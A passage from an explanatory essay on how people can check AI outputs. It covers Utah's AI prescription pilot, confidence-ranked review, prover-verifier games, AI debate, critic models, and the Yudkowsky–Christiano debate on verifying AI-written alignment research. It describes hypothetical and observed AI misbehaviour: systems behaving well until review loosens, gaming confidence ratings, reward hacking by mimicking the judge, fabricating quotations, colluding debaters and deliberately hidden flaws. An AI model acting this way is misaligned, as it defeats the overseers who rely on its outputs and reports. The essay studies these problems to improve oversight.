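The competence of reviewers matters just as much. If physicians notice only half of the dangerous prescriptions, then finding none in 500 puts the upper limit on their rate at 1.2% instead of 0.6%. As with proof checkers, a second physician helps only if the two make different mistakes. Both see the same photographs and questionnaire answers, so neither can notice what the patient left out. Reviewers may also become less careful after approving hundreds of good prescriptions in a row.

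In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides, officials told the medical licensing board that clinicians had agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, and about the best result such a comparison can produce. But there is no settled answer to compare the AI with when physicians disagree, and an AI that repeats a mistake they all make is counted as correct.

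The assumption about behaviour is reasonable for an ordinary product, as long as the company doesn't change the model. An update can introduce new errors after physicians have stopped reading everything. A hostile system could prescribe well in the first two stages and start to do harm in the third. Random sampling gives some protection if physicians choose the sample after the system has prescribed. If the system issued 30 dangerous prescriptions, the chance of a 10% sample missing them all would be about 4%. But all 30 patients would have received their drugs by then, so sampling works only where it is acceptable to discover harm afterwards.

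In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately, because they feared that the AI would authorise renewals without the necessary oversight. State officials refused in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), since a physician was still approving every renewal and the AI would have to prove consistently safe before that changed. This answers the objection only for the first phase, because the board was concerned about renewals that no physician approves. Reviewing every renewal in that phase shows how often the AI is right, but not how much harm its mistakes will do once nobody can stop them.

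The approach also delays evidence that the AI is useful. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with clinicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. An outside team had found possible weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit. The state did not have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

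### Choosing which outputs to inspect

Physicians who can read only a tenth of the prescriptions would want to read the doubtful ones. Utah's pilots already require the AI to refer unclear cases to a person, and the state says it writes the agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring cases less often. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much work people can save if an AI gives a confidence level for each answer and they check the answers with the lowest confidence first.

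Ahuja gave four AI models six kinds of document work from financial firms, such as extracting terms from fund documents and checking whether a closing balance agrees with a list of transactions. Each model did the work in three ways: by answering only, by also citing a source and stating its confidence, and by then rereading and correcting its own answers. Three runs of each produced 5,093 items to score. Ahuja used half the cases to choose a confidence level below which a person would inspect an answer, then applied that level to the other half. The aim was that no more than 1% of items would contain errors that escaped inspection.

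| How the AI worked | Share a person must inspect | Tests that kept within the 1% limit | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| With sources and stated confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| With a second pass to correct itself | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

A stated confidence for each answer gives people a basis for skipping some items, which they otherwise lack. With it they could skip about half, although the answers were no more accurate. When confidence was stated, 52 of every 1,000 items were wrong. A person who inspects the 488 items with the lowest confidence must find at least 42 of those 52 errors to leave no more than 10 behind.

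The second pass exceeded the limit in four of 20 tests and the cheaper arrangement in three. A difference of one test is too small to support Ahuja's conclusion that only the second pass failed to keep to the limit. Both figures suggest that a firm would exceed its limit in about a sixth of its applications. The confidence ratings were also weak. In the second arrangement, a correct item received a higher rating than an incorrect one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the models summarised long documents, the figure fell to 52%.

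In another result relevant to staging, Ahuja found that 57 of 72 combinations of task, model and method got everything right in a single run on a single case, roughly what a firm sees in a demonstration. Only 32 met a stricter standard that covered accuracy over all cases, consistency between runs, real citations and informative confidence ratings. The study is small, and the true gap may be wider because most of its documents were artificial and tidier than real ones.

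Ahuja also found a mistake in the answer key. Two models were marked wrong for correct answers, and a third got a perfect score because it had made the same mistake as the key. Every automatic check had passed, and Ahuja noticed only because a result looked implausible. Physicians who compare an AI's prescriptions with their own judgment similarly risk rejecting correct prescriptions and approving ones that repeat their own mistakes.

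If people inspect the least confident answers first, the AI system can influence what they read. An honest system that reports its confidence accurately saves them a lot of work, but a system trying to get a harmful prescription approved would only need to report high confidence in it. People can guard against this by also inspecting a random sample of the confident answers, but this adds work, and a small sample will catch only a few harmful prescriptions.

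### A molecule that nobody could judge by reading it

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is an often fatal disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to look for a protein that a drug could block to slow the scarring, and the AI selected an enzyme called TNIK. A second AI system then designed molecules to block it. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, these molecules could form a hydrogen bond with a particular part of the enzyme and had a water-repelling piece to fill a deep pocket next to that part. One of them became the drug rentosertib.

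A chemist can follow this explanation and check much of it with a model of the enzyme. It gives a reason to expect that the molecule will bind to TNIK, but no reason to expect that blocking TNIK will help patients or that the molecule will not harm the liver. Nobody can determine those facts from a structure alone, whether a person or an AI designed it. Researchers found out by testing the drug in cells, then animals, then people.

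According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the team took about 18 months to go from choosing TNIK to having a molecule ready for formal preclinical testing. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* puts the usual time at three to five years. In the laboratory, the drug made scar-forming cells less active. In animals, it reduced scarring in several organs, whether it was swallowed, inhaled or applied to the skin. A phase 1 trial then tested its safety in 78 healthy volunteers, who did not know whether they were taking the drug or a placebo. A separate trial in China had similar results.

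The phase 2a trial, published in 2025, was the first to suggest a benefit for patients. Researchers in China randomly divided 71 people with the disease into four groups of about 18. For 12 weeks, the groups took 30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day, 60 milligrams once a day, or a placebo. Patients could continue their usual medication. The researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 in the placebo group. The smallest change that matters to patients is about 80 millilitres. Side effects included liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium, but doctors attributed no serious adverse events in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day to the drug.

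A difference of about 119 millilitres is promising, but the groups were very small. If changes in lung capacity typically vary by about 200 millilitres between patients (an illustrative figure), then with 18 people in each group the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 millilitres. The safety figures are even less certain. If nobody in a group of 18 has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 15%. A reaction that never appeared among the roughly 53 people who took the drug at any dose could still affect up to about 5% of patients.

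Insilico is now running a phase 3 trial, the kind of larger study that regulators usually want before they approve a drug. It announced the start of the trial in July (*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026) and the first patient's dose on 9 September (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The company calls it the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug developed with generative AI. Rentosertib has shown that AI can help to find a molecule worth testing in a large trial, but doctors don't yet know whether the drug keeps patients alive for longer.

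People can act on a drug designed by AI because a trial measures its effects directly. Patients in the placebo group show roughly what would have happened without the drug, and this comparison is equally good whether a chemist or an AI designed it. A drug also cannot change its behavior in response to looser review. The molecule is the same for the first volunteer and the last patient, so what researchers learn in one stage carries over to the next much better than it does for an AI that prescribes. If a patient develops liver problems, the doctor can stop the drug.

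A designer who knew more biology than the researchers might still find a molecule that did well in every trial and caused harm later. Trials protect least against harm that is slow or rare, or that affects people the researchers excluded. People with this disease may take a drug for years, but the phase 2a trial lasted 12 weeks.

### Harm that small stages do not reveal

Staged review works when harm appears soon after people act, stays in proportion to the number of people exposed, and is bearable at that scale. In the expected-value model, each stage keeps the possible loss small while people estimate the chance of harm, but this fails for several kinds of harm.

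Delayed harm can appear after a system has passed every stage. The first two stages of the Utah pilot can end after 12 weeks, which is also how long the rentosertib trial lasted. Suppose a treatment does damage that shows only after six months, and 1,000 new patients a month start taking it once review has loosened. About 6,000 will have begun treatment before the first of them falls ill. Longer stages would help, but people rarely know in advance how long to wait, and patients who need the treatment would have to wait longer for it.

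When harm is irreversible, reviewing decisions afterwards loses much of its value. Isotretinoin, an oral drug for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects, and a physician who discovers a wrong prescription a week later may be too late. Utah does not let Nolla's system prescribe it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that the worse a mistake would be, and the harder to undo, the less willing it is to test an AI on that task. The rule is sensible, but it means that staging helps people least with the outputs they most need to check. Physicians can still approve every such prescription in advance, but this saves them no review time and lets through any errors they miss.

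Some harm arises only when very many people use an output. Clindamycin, one of the drugs on Nolla's list, is an antibiotic, and widespread antibiotic use encourages resistant bacteria. Two physicians could correctly approve clindamycin for each of 500 patients and see no problem, yet prescribing it in the same way to millions of people might make it less effective for everyone. A popular system also attracts people who want to misuse it. The weaknesses that the outside team found in Doctronic's system mattered little when a few hundred ordinary patients used it, but one person who learned to exploit them could teach thousands of others online.

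A single AI that treats a whole population can repeat the same mistake across that population, while a thousand doctors would make different mistakes and some would notice their colleagues'. If an update led Nolla's system to misread one answer on the questionnaire, every patient who gave that answer would get the wrong treatment until somebody found the fault. A company can limit the harm by putting each update through the stages again, starting with a few patients.

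The bacon microbe would pose most of these difficulties at once. Biologists could grow it in sealed tanks, feed the bacon to animals and then to volunteers, and stop at any point. But they could not release a little of it into a river as a cautious next stage, because a microbe that thrives there would multiply and spread, and they could not recall it.

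## Training models to give answers people can check

When biologists cannot release a microbe gradually, they have to find its faults by studying the design, and a clear explanation would help them. Rewarding a model when readers approve of its answers might make its explanations clearer, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) showed that training on human approval can raise approval without raising correctness. Other researchers have therefore used a second model to look for errors.

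### A prover that writes right and wrong solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI describe one such method in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large language model, the prover, solves grade-school math word problems. A much smaller model, the verifier, scores each solution, and a solution counts as convincing if it gets a high score. In half of its attempts, the prover has a "helpful" role, and the researchers reward it for solutions that are correct and convincing. In the other half, it has a "sneaky" role, and they reward it for solutions that are wrong but convincing.

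The sneaky prover's early attempts were often absurd. When asked how many glasses of lemonade a seller had left, it discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade". Later, its mistakes were harder to spot. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The prover wrote that 1,150 ÷ 400 is 3.25, rounded this up to four gallons and concluded that each flatmate owes $100. The correct result is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each owes $75. Every step after the false division is sound, and the verifier gave the solution a high score.

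The ideal verifier would accept every correct solution from the helpful prover and reject every wrong one, even from a prover trying to fool it. In the earlier model of checking, this means f = 0 and d = 1. Kirchner and colleagues proved that this is the only outcome an idealized version of the game can settle on. In that version, the verifier first commits to a way of scoring, and the prover then responds as well as it can. If a wrong solution scored well, the sneaky prover would use it, so the verifier would do better to score differently. Real language models don't meet the theorem's assumptions, so the researchers could only try to get close to this outcome.

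The researchers trained the models in rounds. In each round, they first trained the verifier on solutions written by the original prover and the provers from earlier rounds. The problems had known answers, and half the solutions were right and half wrong. They then trained the prover against this verifier until the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as well as the helpful prover's correct ones. For the next round, they went back to the original versions of both models and kept only the solutions, so the new verifier could learn from the wrong solutions that had fooled the old one.

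Kirchner and colleagues also attacked their verifiers with new provers trained only to deceive, and fooling the verifier took more training as the rounds went on. After the first round, none of these provers fooled a verifier one hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. A verifier one thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable until the fifth round. The method failed when the verifier was one ten-thousandth of the prover's size. It also failed when the two were the same size, and the researchers suspect this is because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it.

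### What people could judge in 45 seconds

The verifier stood in for human readers, so Kirchner and colleagues also tested 75 people. Participants had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. They saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, received no feedback, and made 15,983 judgments in total.

For comparison, the researchers also trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem several times and became largely unintelligible. People judged them more slowly and less accurately than the original model's solutions. With the helpful prover's solutions, people became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged these about as well as the original model's, and more of the helpful prover's solutions were correct. Kirchner and colleagues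 present the human results as graphs, without exact percentages.

The helpful prover still got fewer answers right than the one trained only for correctness, a cost that they call the "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the figures at 60% and 80%. Whether the tax is worth paying depends on how much better people can judge the clearer solutions. The table uses those two figures, with invented rates for how often people judge a solution correctly:

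| Solutions that are correct | Solutions people judge correctly | Correct ones accepted, per 100 | Wrong ones accepted, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | No check | 80 | 20 |
| 80% | 60% | 48 | 8 |
| 60% | 80% | 48 | 8 |
| 60% | 90% | 54 | 4 |

If people correctly judge 60% of the accurate prover's obscure solutions and 80% of the less accurate prover's clear ones, the two provers are equally useful. If they correctly judge 90% of the clear ones, the less accurate prover gives them more correct answers and fewer false acceptances. Where mistakes do little harm, though, people might prefer to use the accurate prover without checking its solutions.

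A pilot study suggested that the training also makes deception harder to spot. Ten people had a minute to judge each solution, and sneaky solutions from later rounds fooled them more often than those from earlier rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have become tired, and the researchers call the pilot potentially flawed. The result would be worrying if it held up, because the same model writes both the clear solutions and the sneaky ones, so a developer who trains it to write clearly also trains it to hide mistakes.

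These experiments used models from the GPT-4 family and easy problems, so the size of the tax is weak evidence about current systems. Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by having one model find the answer and a second explain it, and Kim and Lee have since tried this. They trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were right. A prover trained in their version of the ordinary game got 22.3% right. Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator also has to keep the solver's answer when it is wrong, so about 43% of the translations supported a wrong answer that a reader would have to catch.

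### Debate and what a weak judge can decide

In a debate, two models argue before a judge who knows less than either of them, and only one can win. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases this proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Counting prime numbers shows how this could work. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. The judge can add and can test a single number, but has no time to test all 16. Alice has to divide her total between the lower and upper halves. She correctly claims four primes up to 8, so she has to claim three from 9 to 16, where there are only two. Her opponent, Bob, challenges the upper half. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the second group. She claims one prime in 13 and 14 and one in 15 and 16. Bob challenges the last pair,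 so Alice has to say that 15 is prime, and the judge sees that it is 3 × 5. If she had put the false prime elsewhere, Bob would have challenged the groups that contained it. Four halvings are enough to get from 16 numbers to one, and 40 are enough for a trillion.

Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could settle any problem in the class PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With one debater and no opponent, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, such as factoring, where a correct answer comes with a short proof. Most experts believe that NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

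The theorem also assumes that the judge never gets a simple step wrong. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and said that only experiments could show whether people are good enough judges. They worried, for example, that people might stick to what they already believed. They also considered a misaligned AI that talks its judge into something dangerous, as Armstrong feared an oracle might. They thought that a single short sentence was unlikely to be enough to do this, and that the opponent could win by exposing the attempt.

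### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Bob could always find Alice's false prime because he could count the primes himself. In harder debates, a dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many parts that finding the false one would take more computing power than anyone has. The honest debater can then lose even if both debaters know the argument contains a mistake. These "obfuscated arguments" appeared in early debate experiments without being planned.

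*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes rules under which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with far more. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. For a large program, they would have to explain why every piece of the code works.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the debate short by giving Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. Alice must then choose a part and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

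Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 100 statements, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Under the old rules, Bob would have to pick out the false one, and a guess would be right 1% of the time. He can instead give each statement a 99% probability of being true under the new rules. Alice doesn't know which probability to dispute, so on average she gains nothing by disputing any, and Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can do this without much more computing than Alice uses.

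Some correct arguments also lose under these rules. If a conclusion needs 100 independent statements to be true, it has a 37% chance of being right when each statement has a 99% chance, and a 90% chance when each has a 99.9% chance. People can rarely judge probabilities that precisely, so the guarantee for honest provers covers only "stable" arguments, in which slightly changing the statements' probabilities doesn't change the conclusion's probability much. A programmer could make an argument more stable with overlapping tests, so that doubt about one matters less. An honest Alice may lose if she has no stable argument, but a dishonest one still cannot expect to win. A long proof in which every step is essential might well be unstable, but people can use Lean to check it.

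The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. The current version, from July 2026, has six authors, three of whom found and corrected the error.

### How much debate helps real judges

A fair test has to compare debate with something simpler. Some researchers let the judge answer directly, and others use "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people judged questions about a text that only the debaters had read. They were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. Their accuracy rose when the debaters were more skilled but fell when the adviser was, because a skilled adviser is better at defending a wrong answer.

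The experiments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also hid the text from the judges, and debates between models helped both human judges and weaker models acting as judges. But hiding the text gives debate an advantage, since the debaters can quote it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used models as judges and found debate better than consultancy on every kind of task. But debate clearly helped more than letting the judge answer directly only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Biologists who have a complete genome lack understanding more than information, so these results are less encouraging for them.

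The newest experiment with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), hid no text. Its 507 participants were not experts in the subjects. They chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the technology. The researchers also tried models as judges, and in the cases below they did not give the models a false belief.

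| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Several people, voting by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The improvement for individual people is statistically significant, but the percentages represent a rise from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people. With so few people, the true rate of correct answers after a debate could be from about 47% to 68%. Debate corrected many false beliefs, but it may have left individual judges hardly more accurate than chance. Votes weighted by each person's confidence did better. Confidence was generally informative. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, though only about a quarter of judgments met that standard.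 The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

### Training a model against a critic

Developers can also use debate during training and drop it afterwards. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts are used to reward another.) A smaller Gemini model judged the solutions without access to the correct answers. When this judge worked alone, the model being trained soon learned to fool it by inserting text into its solutions that looked as if the judge had written it. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. Its answers got worse while its rewards kept rising.

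In the debate version, the same model also wrote critiques of the solutions, and the judge read the critiques before deciding. Accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7% instead of falling. The judge alone reached 72.6% and training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between them. The steady accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

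The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. Even then, it used bold type and emphatic language, and with a weakened judge it invented quotations from the solution it was criticizing. The limit kept training stable but may have stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors.

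### AI critics that point out bugs

When a model points out a fault, a person can check the claim before acting on it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to point out faults in AI-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, and they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

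The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms. A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time and could lead to a needless change in working code. But if a critic's report includes an input that should make the program fail, the reviewer can check by running the program on that input. This resembles the proposal to ask an oracle for the most serious bug in a program.

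Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured how a critic affected model judges' decisions on programming problems and logic puzzles. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those pairings, the judge accepted 7 to 10 fewer of every 100 wrong answers, which raises d in the earlier model of checking by 0.07 to 0.10. It rejected about as many correct answers as before, so f hardly changes. That improvement would bring a checker who catches 85% of harmful outputs up to the roughly 90% needed when the possible loss is a thousand times the gain. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument had no measurable effect.

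In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked answers less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarize. People can become careless in the same way. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), most work on verification either uses it for training or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people got AI help with 122 difficult items. One form of help raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw the assistant's verdict and reasoning did worse than they did without help when the assistant was wrong. Showing raters two opposing arguments avoided this but also didn't help when the assistant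 was right, so they may have ignored the arguments.

### Using these methods on a confined system

The developers of a confined system would first have to decide who trains its verifier. Kirchner and colleagues needed problems with known answers, which exist for school mathematics but not for new microbes. They did not test whether a verifier's skill carries over to other subjects, and one trained on mathematics might not recognize a dangerous gene.

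A hostile system also shouldn't supply the wrong solutions used to train the verifier. As the sneaky prover, it could save its best tricks for later, which would make the verifier look more robust than it was. Developers could use a different model as the sneaky prover, but if that model were less capable, the verifier wouldn't be trained on the tricks that only the confined system could devise.

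Debate has a similar weakness. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win. Models that are already misaligned "could easily collude" to fool the judge. They therefore propose training models for debate before the models become misaligned, and later running full debates occasionally to catch bad behavior. There is some evidence that the training can override bad instructions. When Kenton and colleagues told the model to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction because correct answers earned more reward. They call this a relatively mild test, since an instruction is probably easier to override than a learned aim.

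Honest models can also let harmful outputs through if they share an error. Suppose the producer and the critic both learned from the same mistaken papers that a certain microbe dies in cold water. The critic then has no reason to raise the subject with the biologists. If the critic shares half of the producer's errors and catches 80% of the rest, it catches only 40% overall. Adding more copies of the same critic would not raise that figure.

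Carro and colleagues found that copies can even make matters worse. They gave three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different starting beliefs and let them discuss each question after a debate. A copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, these rates were 18.7% and 25.8%. But the mixed panels also had more varied instructions, and the two kinds of panel differed significantly, in the statistical sense, only when they had seven members. Models from different companies would probably share fewer errors than copies do, although they learn from much of the same literature.

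A critic could help the biologists even if they didn't trust it. If it reported that a certain gene would let the microbe survive in a river, they could remove the gene or test the microbe in a sealed tank of river water. If it reported no problems, they would learn much less, because a critic that shared the producer's error or was colluding with the producer would also report none.

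## AI-written safety research: work with no mechanical test

People could also use a confined system to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. They confined the system because that problem is unsolved. In a LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's views, one reader proposed asking a confined language model for a future textbook on alignment. The model would be about as capable as ten copies of the mathematician Terence Tao working on the book for 20 years. Today's experts would check the book before anyone used it.

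The reader thought there ought to be a range of ability in which a model could write such a book but couldn't deceive its readers from inside the box. People evolved to resist manipulation but not to do mathematics, so an AI whose abilities grew evenly would overtake them at mathematics first. Others doubted this because a safe design has to withstand attack, so its author would need to think like an attacker, and because the subject is largely about agents and deception. The reader answered that some people are excellent at computer security and hopeless at deceiving others.

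Events in 2026 partly support the reader. In November, Claude and a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, while leading models still fell short of one research group's standard for its own employees. AI's abilities have therefore grown unevenly, and mathematics did come early. But one critic in the discussion had argued that most alignment work is working out what an agent is and which questions to ask, rather than proving hard theorems. If the critic is right, a model won't be able to write the textbook until it has acquired that kind of judgment, which models have been slowest to learn.

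The reader also suggested resetting the model, asking for several textbooks and comparing them. This would expose many honest mistakes, though not the ones that every copy makes. It is less reliable against a hostile author. Suppose a textbook has 100 places where its author could hide a flaw. If ten copies of the model each chose a place at random, the chance of all ten choosing the same one would be 1 in 10¹⁸. But if each copy worked out which place the reviewers were least likely to inspect, all ten would choose that place without communicating.

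False acceptance would be unusually harmful here because people would use the book to build the next system or decide how far to trust that system. A wrong theorem about prime numbers does little harm while mathematicians look for the error, but a wrong test for deception could pass every system people later built, including those they then asked for better tests. Mistakes accumulate even without such feedback. If each generation of AI helps make the next one safe, and people are right to accept its research 95% of the time, they have about a 60% chance of being right ten times in a row.

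### Can people check a plan they could not have made?

Yudkowsky rejects this kind of plan in *AGI Ruin* (2022, revised 2025). He considers using an AI to carry out a "pivotal act", a step large enough to end the danger that somebody will build a lethal AI. He argues that people would not need the AI's help if they already knew how to take such a step, so a useful plan must rely on something about the world that the AI has worked out and people have not. Without that knowledge, people can't predict everything the plan will do, so they can't check it beforehand. He concludes that no output is both checkable by people and powerful enough to save the world. He adds that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's actions in some field, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field.

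He gives the example of an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century who saw the complete design would not understand why cold air came out, because the machine depends on physical laws that nobody knew then. Similarly, an alignment textbook might describe a training method that depends on facts about minds that no current researcher knows.

The argument's weak step is inferring that people cannot check something because they did not already know it. A thirteenth-century engineer who learned from a good textbook that a gas cools as it expands, and tested this with a bladder and a valve, could follow much of the design. Learning physics took far less time than discovering it did. Yudkowsky also asks for more foresight than people normally have, since nobody can foresee every effect of a drug or a bridge. That demand would be excessive if the author were honest, but it is more reasonable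 if the author is hostile, because the effect that reviewers failed to foresee may be the one the author intended.

Yudkowsky does not think a second AI would solve the problem. If one system checked another's designs, the designer could offer the checker a share of the gains from approving a harmful design. He also doubts the human experts, because he thinks the field of AI safety is making no real progress and could not recognise it if it did. If he is right, approval by today's experts would mean little even if the AI author were honest. The proposal does face a difficulty that mathematicians using Lean do not, since alignment researchers disagree about which problems are central. Yudkowsky and Christiano would both be natural reviewers, but they might well disagree about whether a chapter had solved anything.

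### Trying things out

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argues that in practical research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Physicists can confirm that quantum mechanics explains known phenomena far more easily than they could have invented it, and an engineer can tell whether a quantum computer works without knowing how to build one. Christiano thinks the same is true of alignment research, though he concedes that the evidence for such "fuzzy" fields is less objective.

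Most of the clear examples involve a trial, such as a buyer running the software or giving the quantum computer a problem. Christiano notes that even in machine learning, a reader needs more than the paper usually contains to check a result, such as the code or an independent replication. Yudkowsky's argument is about predicting effects before anybody acts, so he and Christiano are partly discussing different kinds of check. Someone from the thirteenth century could switch on the air conditioner and feel the cold air. Researchers can likewise test a new training method if they can try it on a system too weak to do much damage. But they can't test it safely if the only informative trial is to run the powerful system that the method was supposed to make safe.

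Christiano also dislikes the idea of a pivotal act, and his argument doesn't depend on one. If AI contributes many small results, none has to save the world alone, and people can test each one before they build on it. This is an advantage over a single enormous textbook, but small results can still add up to a method that nobody has tested as a whole.

Experts sometimes miss mistakes for years. One participant in the debate cited Alfred Kempe's proof that four colors are enough for any map, which mathematicians accepted for 11 years before one of them found a flaw. Kempe was honest and his proof was short enough to read in an afternoon, so a proof written to deceive might have been accepted for even longer.

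Christiano argues that deliberate deception is also difficult. He thinks it would be much harder to make computer hardware that only seems useful, even after careful evaluation, than to make useful hardware. He also thinks that recognising a correct argument that the hardware was useless would be much easier than designing the deception. This makes sense for a product that people can run and measure. But for a theory about systems that don't exist yet, the deceiver may have the easier task, because nobody can take a measurement that would disprove the theory.

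### Properties that nobody thinks to check

John Wentworth, who also doubts that formal specifications save much work, accepts that some things are easy to check. But he thinks people who argue that checking is easier than producing choose their examples from problems that come with an easy test. In most fields, he argues, the difficult part is knowing what to ask and what to pay attention to, and somebody who knew that would already have much of the expertise they hoped to get.

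One of Wentworth's examples is an office chair. A buyer can see at once that it holds a person's weight and feels comfortable. But the chair, desk and screen may together put the buyer's neck at an awkward angle. The buyer adjusts without noticing, gets a sore neck hours later, and doesn't suspect the chair. A critic replied that people still buy good chairs they could never have made. Wentworth agreed that people can easily get others to supply the properties that are easy to check. He worries that, with AI, those properties don't include everything people need to survive.

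Both are right about chairs. Buyers benefit from a chair even if it hurts their necks, and they can buy another when they find the cause. How much this helps with alignment research depends on whether people would get a similar second chance. A method that made models more honest in tests and slightly worse at arithmetic would be like the chair. But if a method made models more honest in tests because they had learned to recognise tests, its users might not find out until they had trusted such a model with something important.

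Wentworth and Christiano have also disagreed about how reliable a check has to be. Wentworth argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers aren't expected to catch every mistake, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

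Whether a meaningful chance of detection is enough depends on what a single missed flaw could do. Suppose reviewers catch each deliberate flaw 30% of the time. An AI that plants flaws in ten results has a 97% chance of being caught at least once, after which people would distrust everything it had written. That strongly deters an AI that needs to succeed repeatedly. But the first flaw has a 70% chance of getting through, and if it is in the method used to make the next system safe, people may not get the chance to catch later ones.

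A hostile author can also put most of its effort into hiding one flaw, while reviewers have to check every page. If reviewers have 10,000 hours for a book of 1,000 pages, each page gets ten hours, but the author can spend far longer disguising a flaw on a single page. Christiano thinks this is almost the only reason such checks are hard. He would use other AI systems to search for flaws, because people can confirm a correctly reported flaw much more easily than they can find one themselves.

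### Programs that halt

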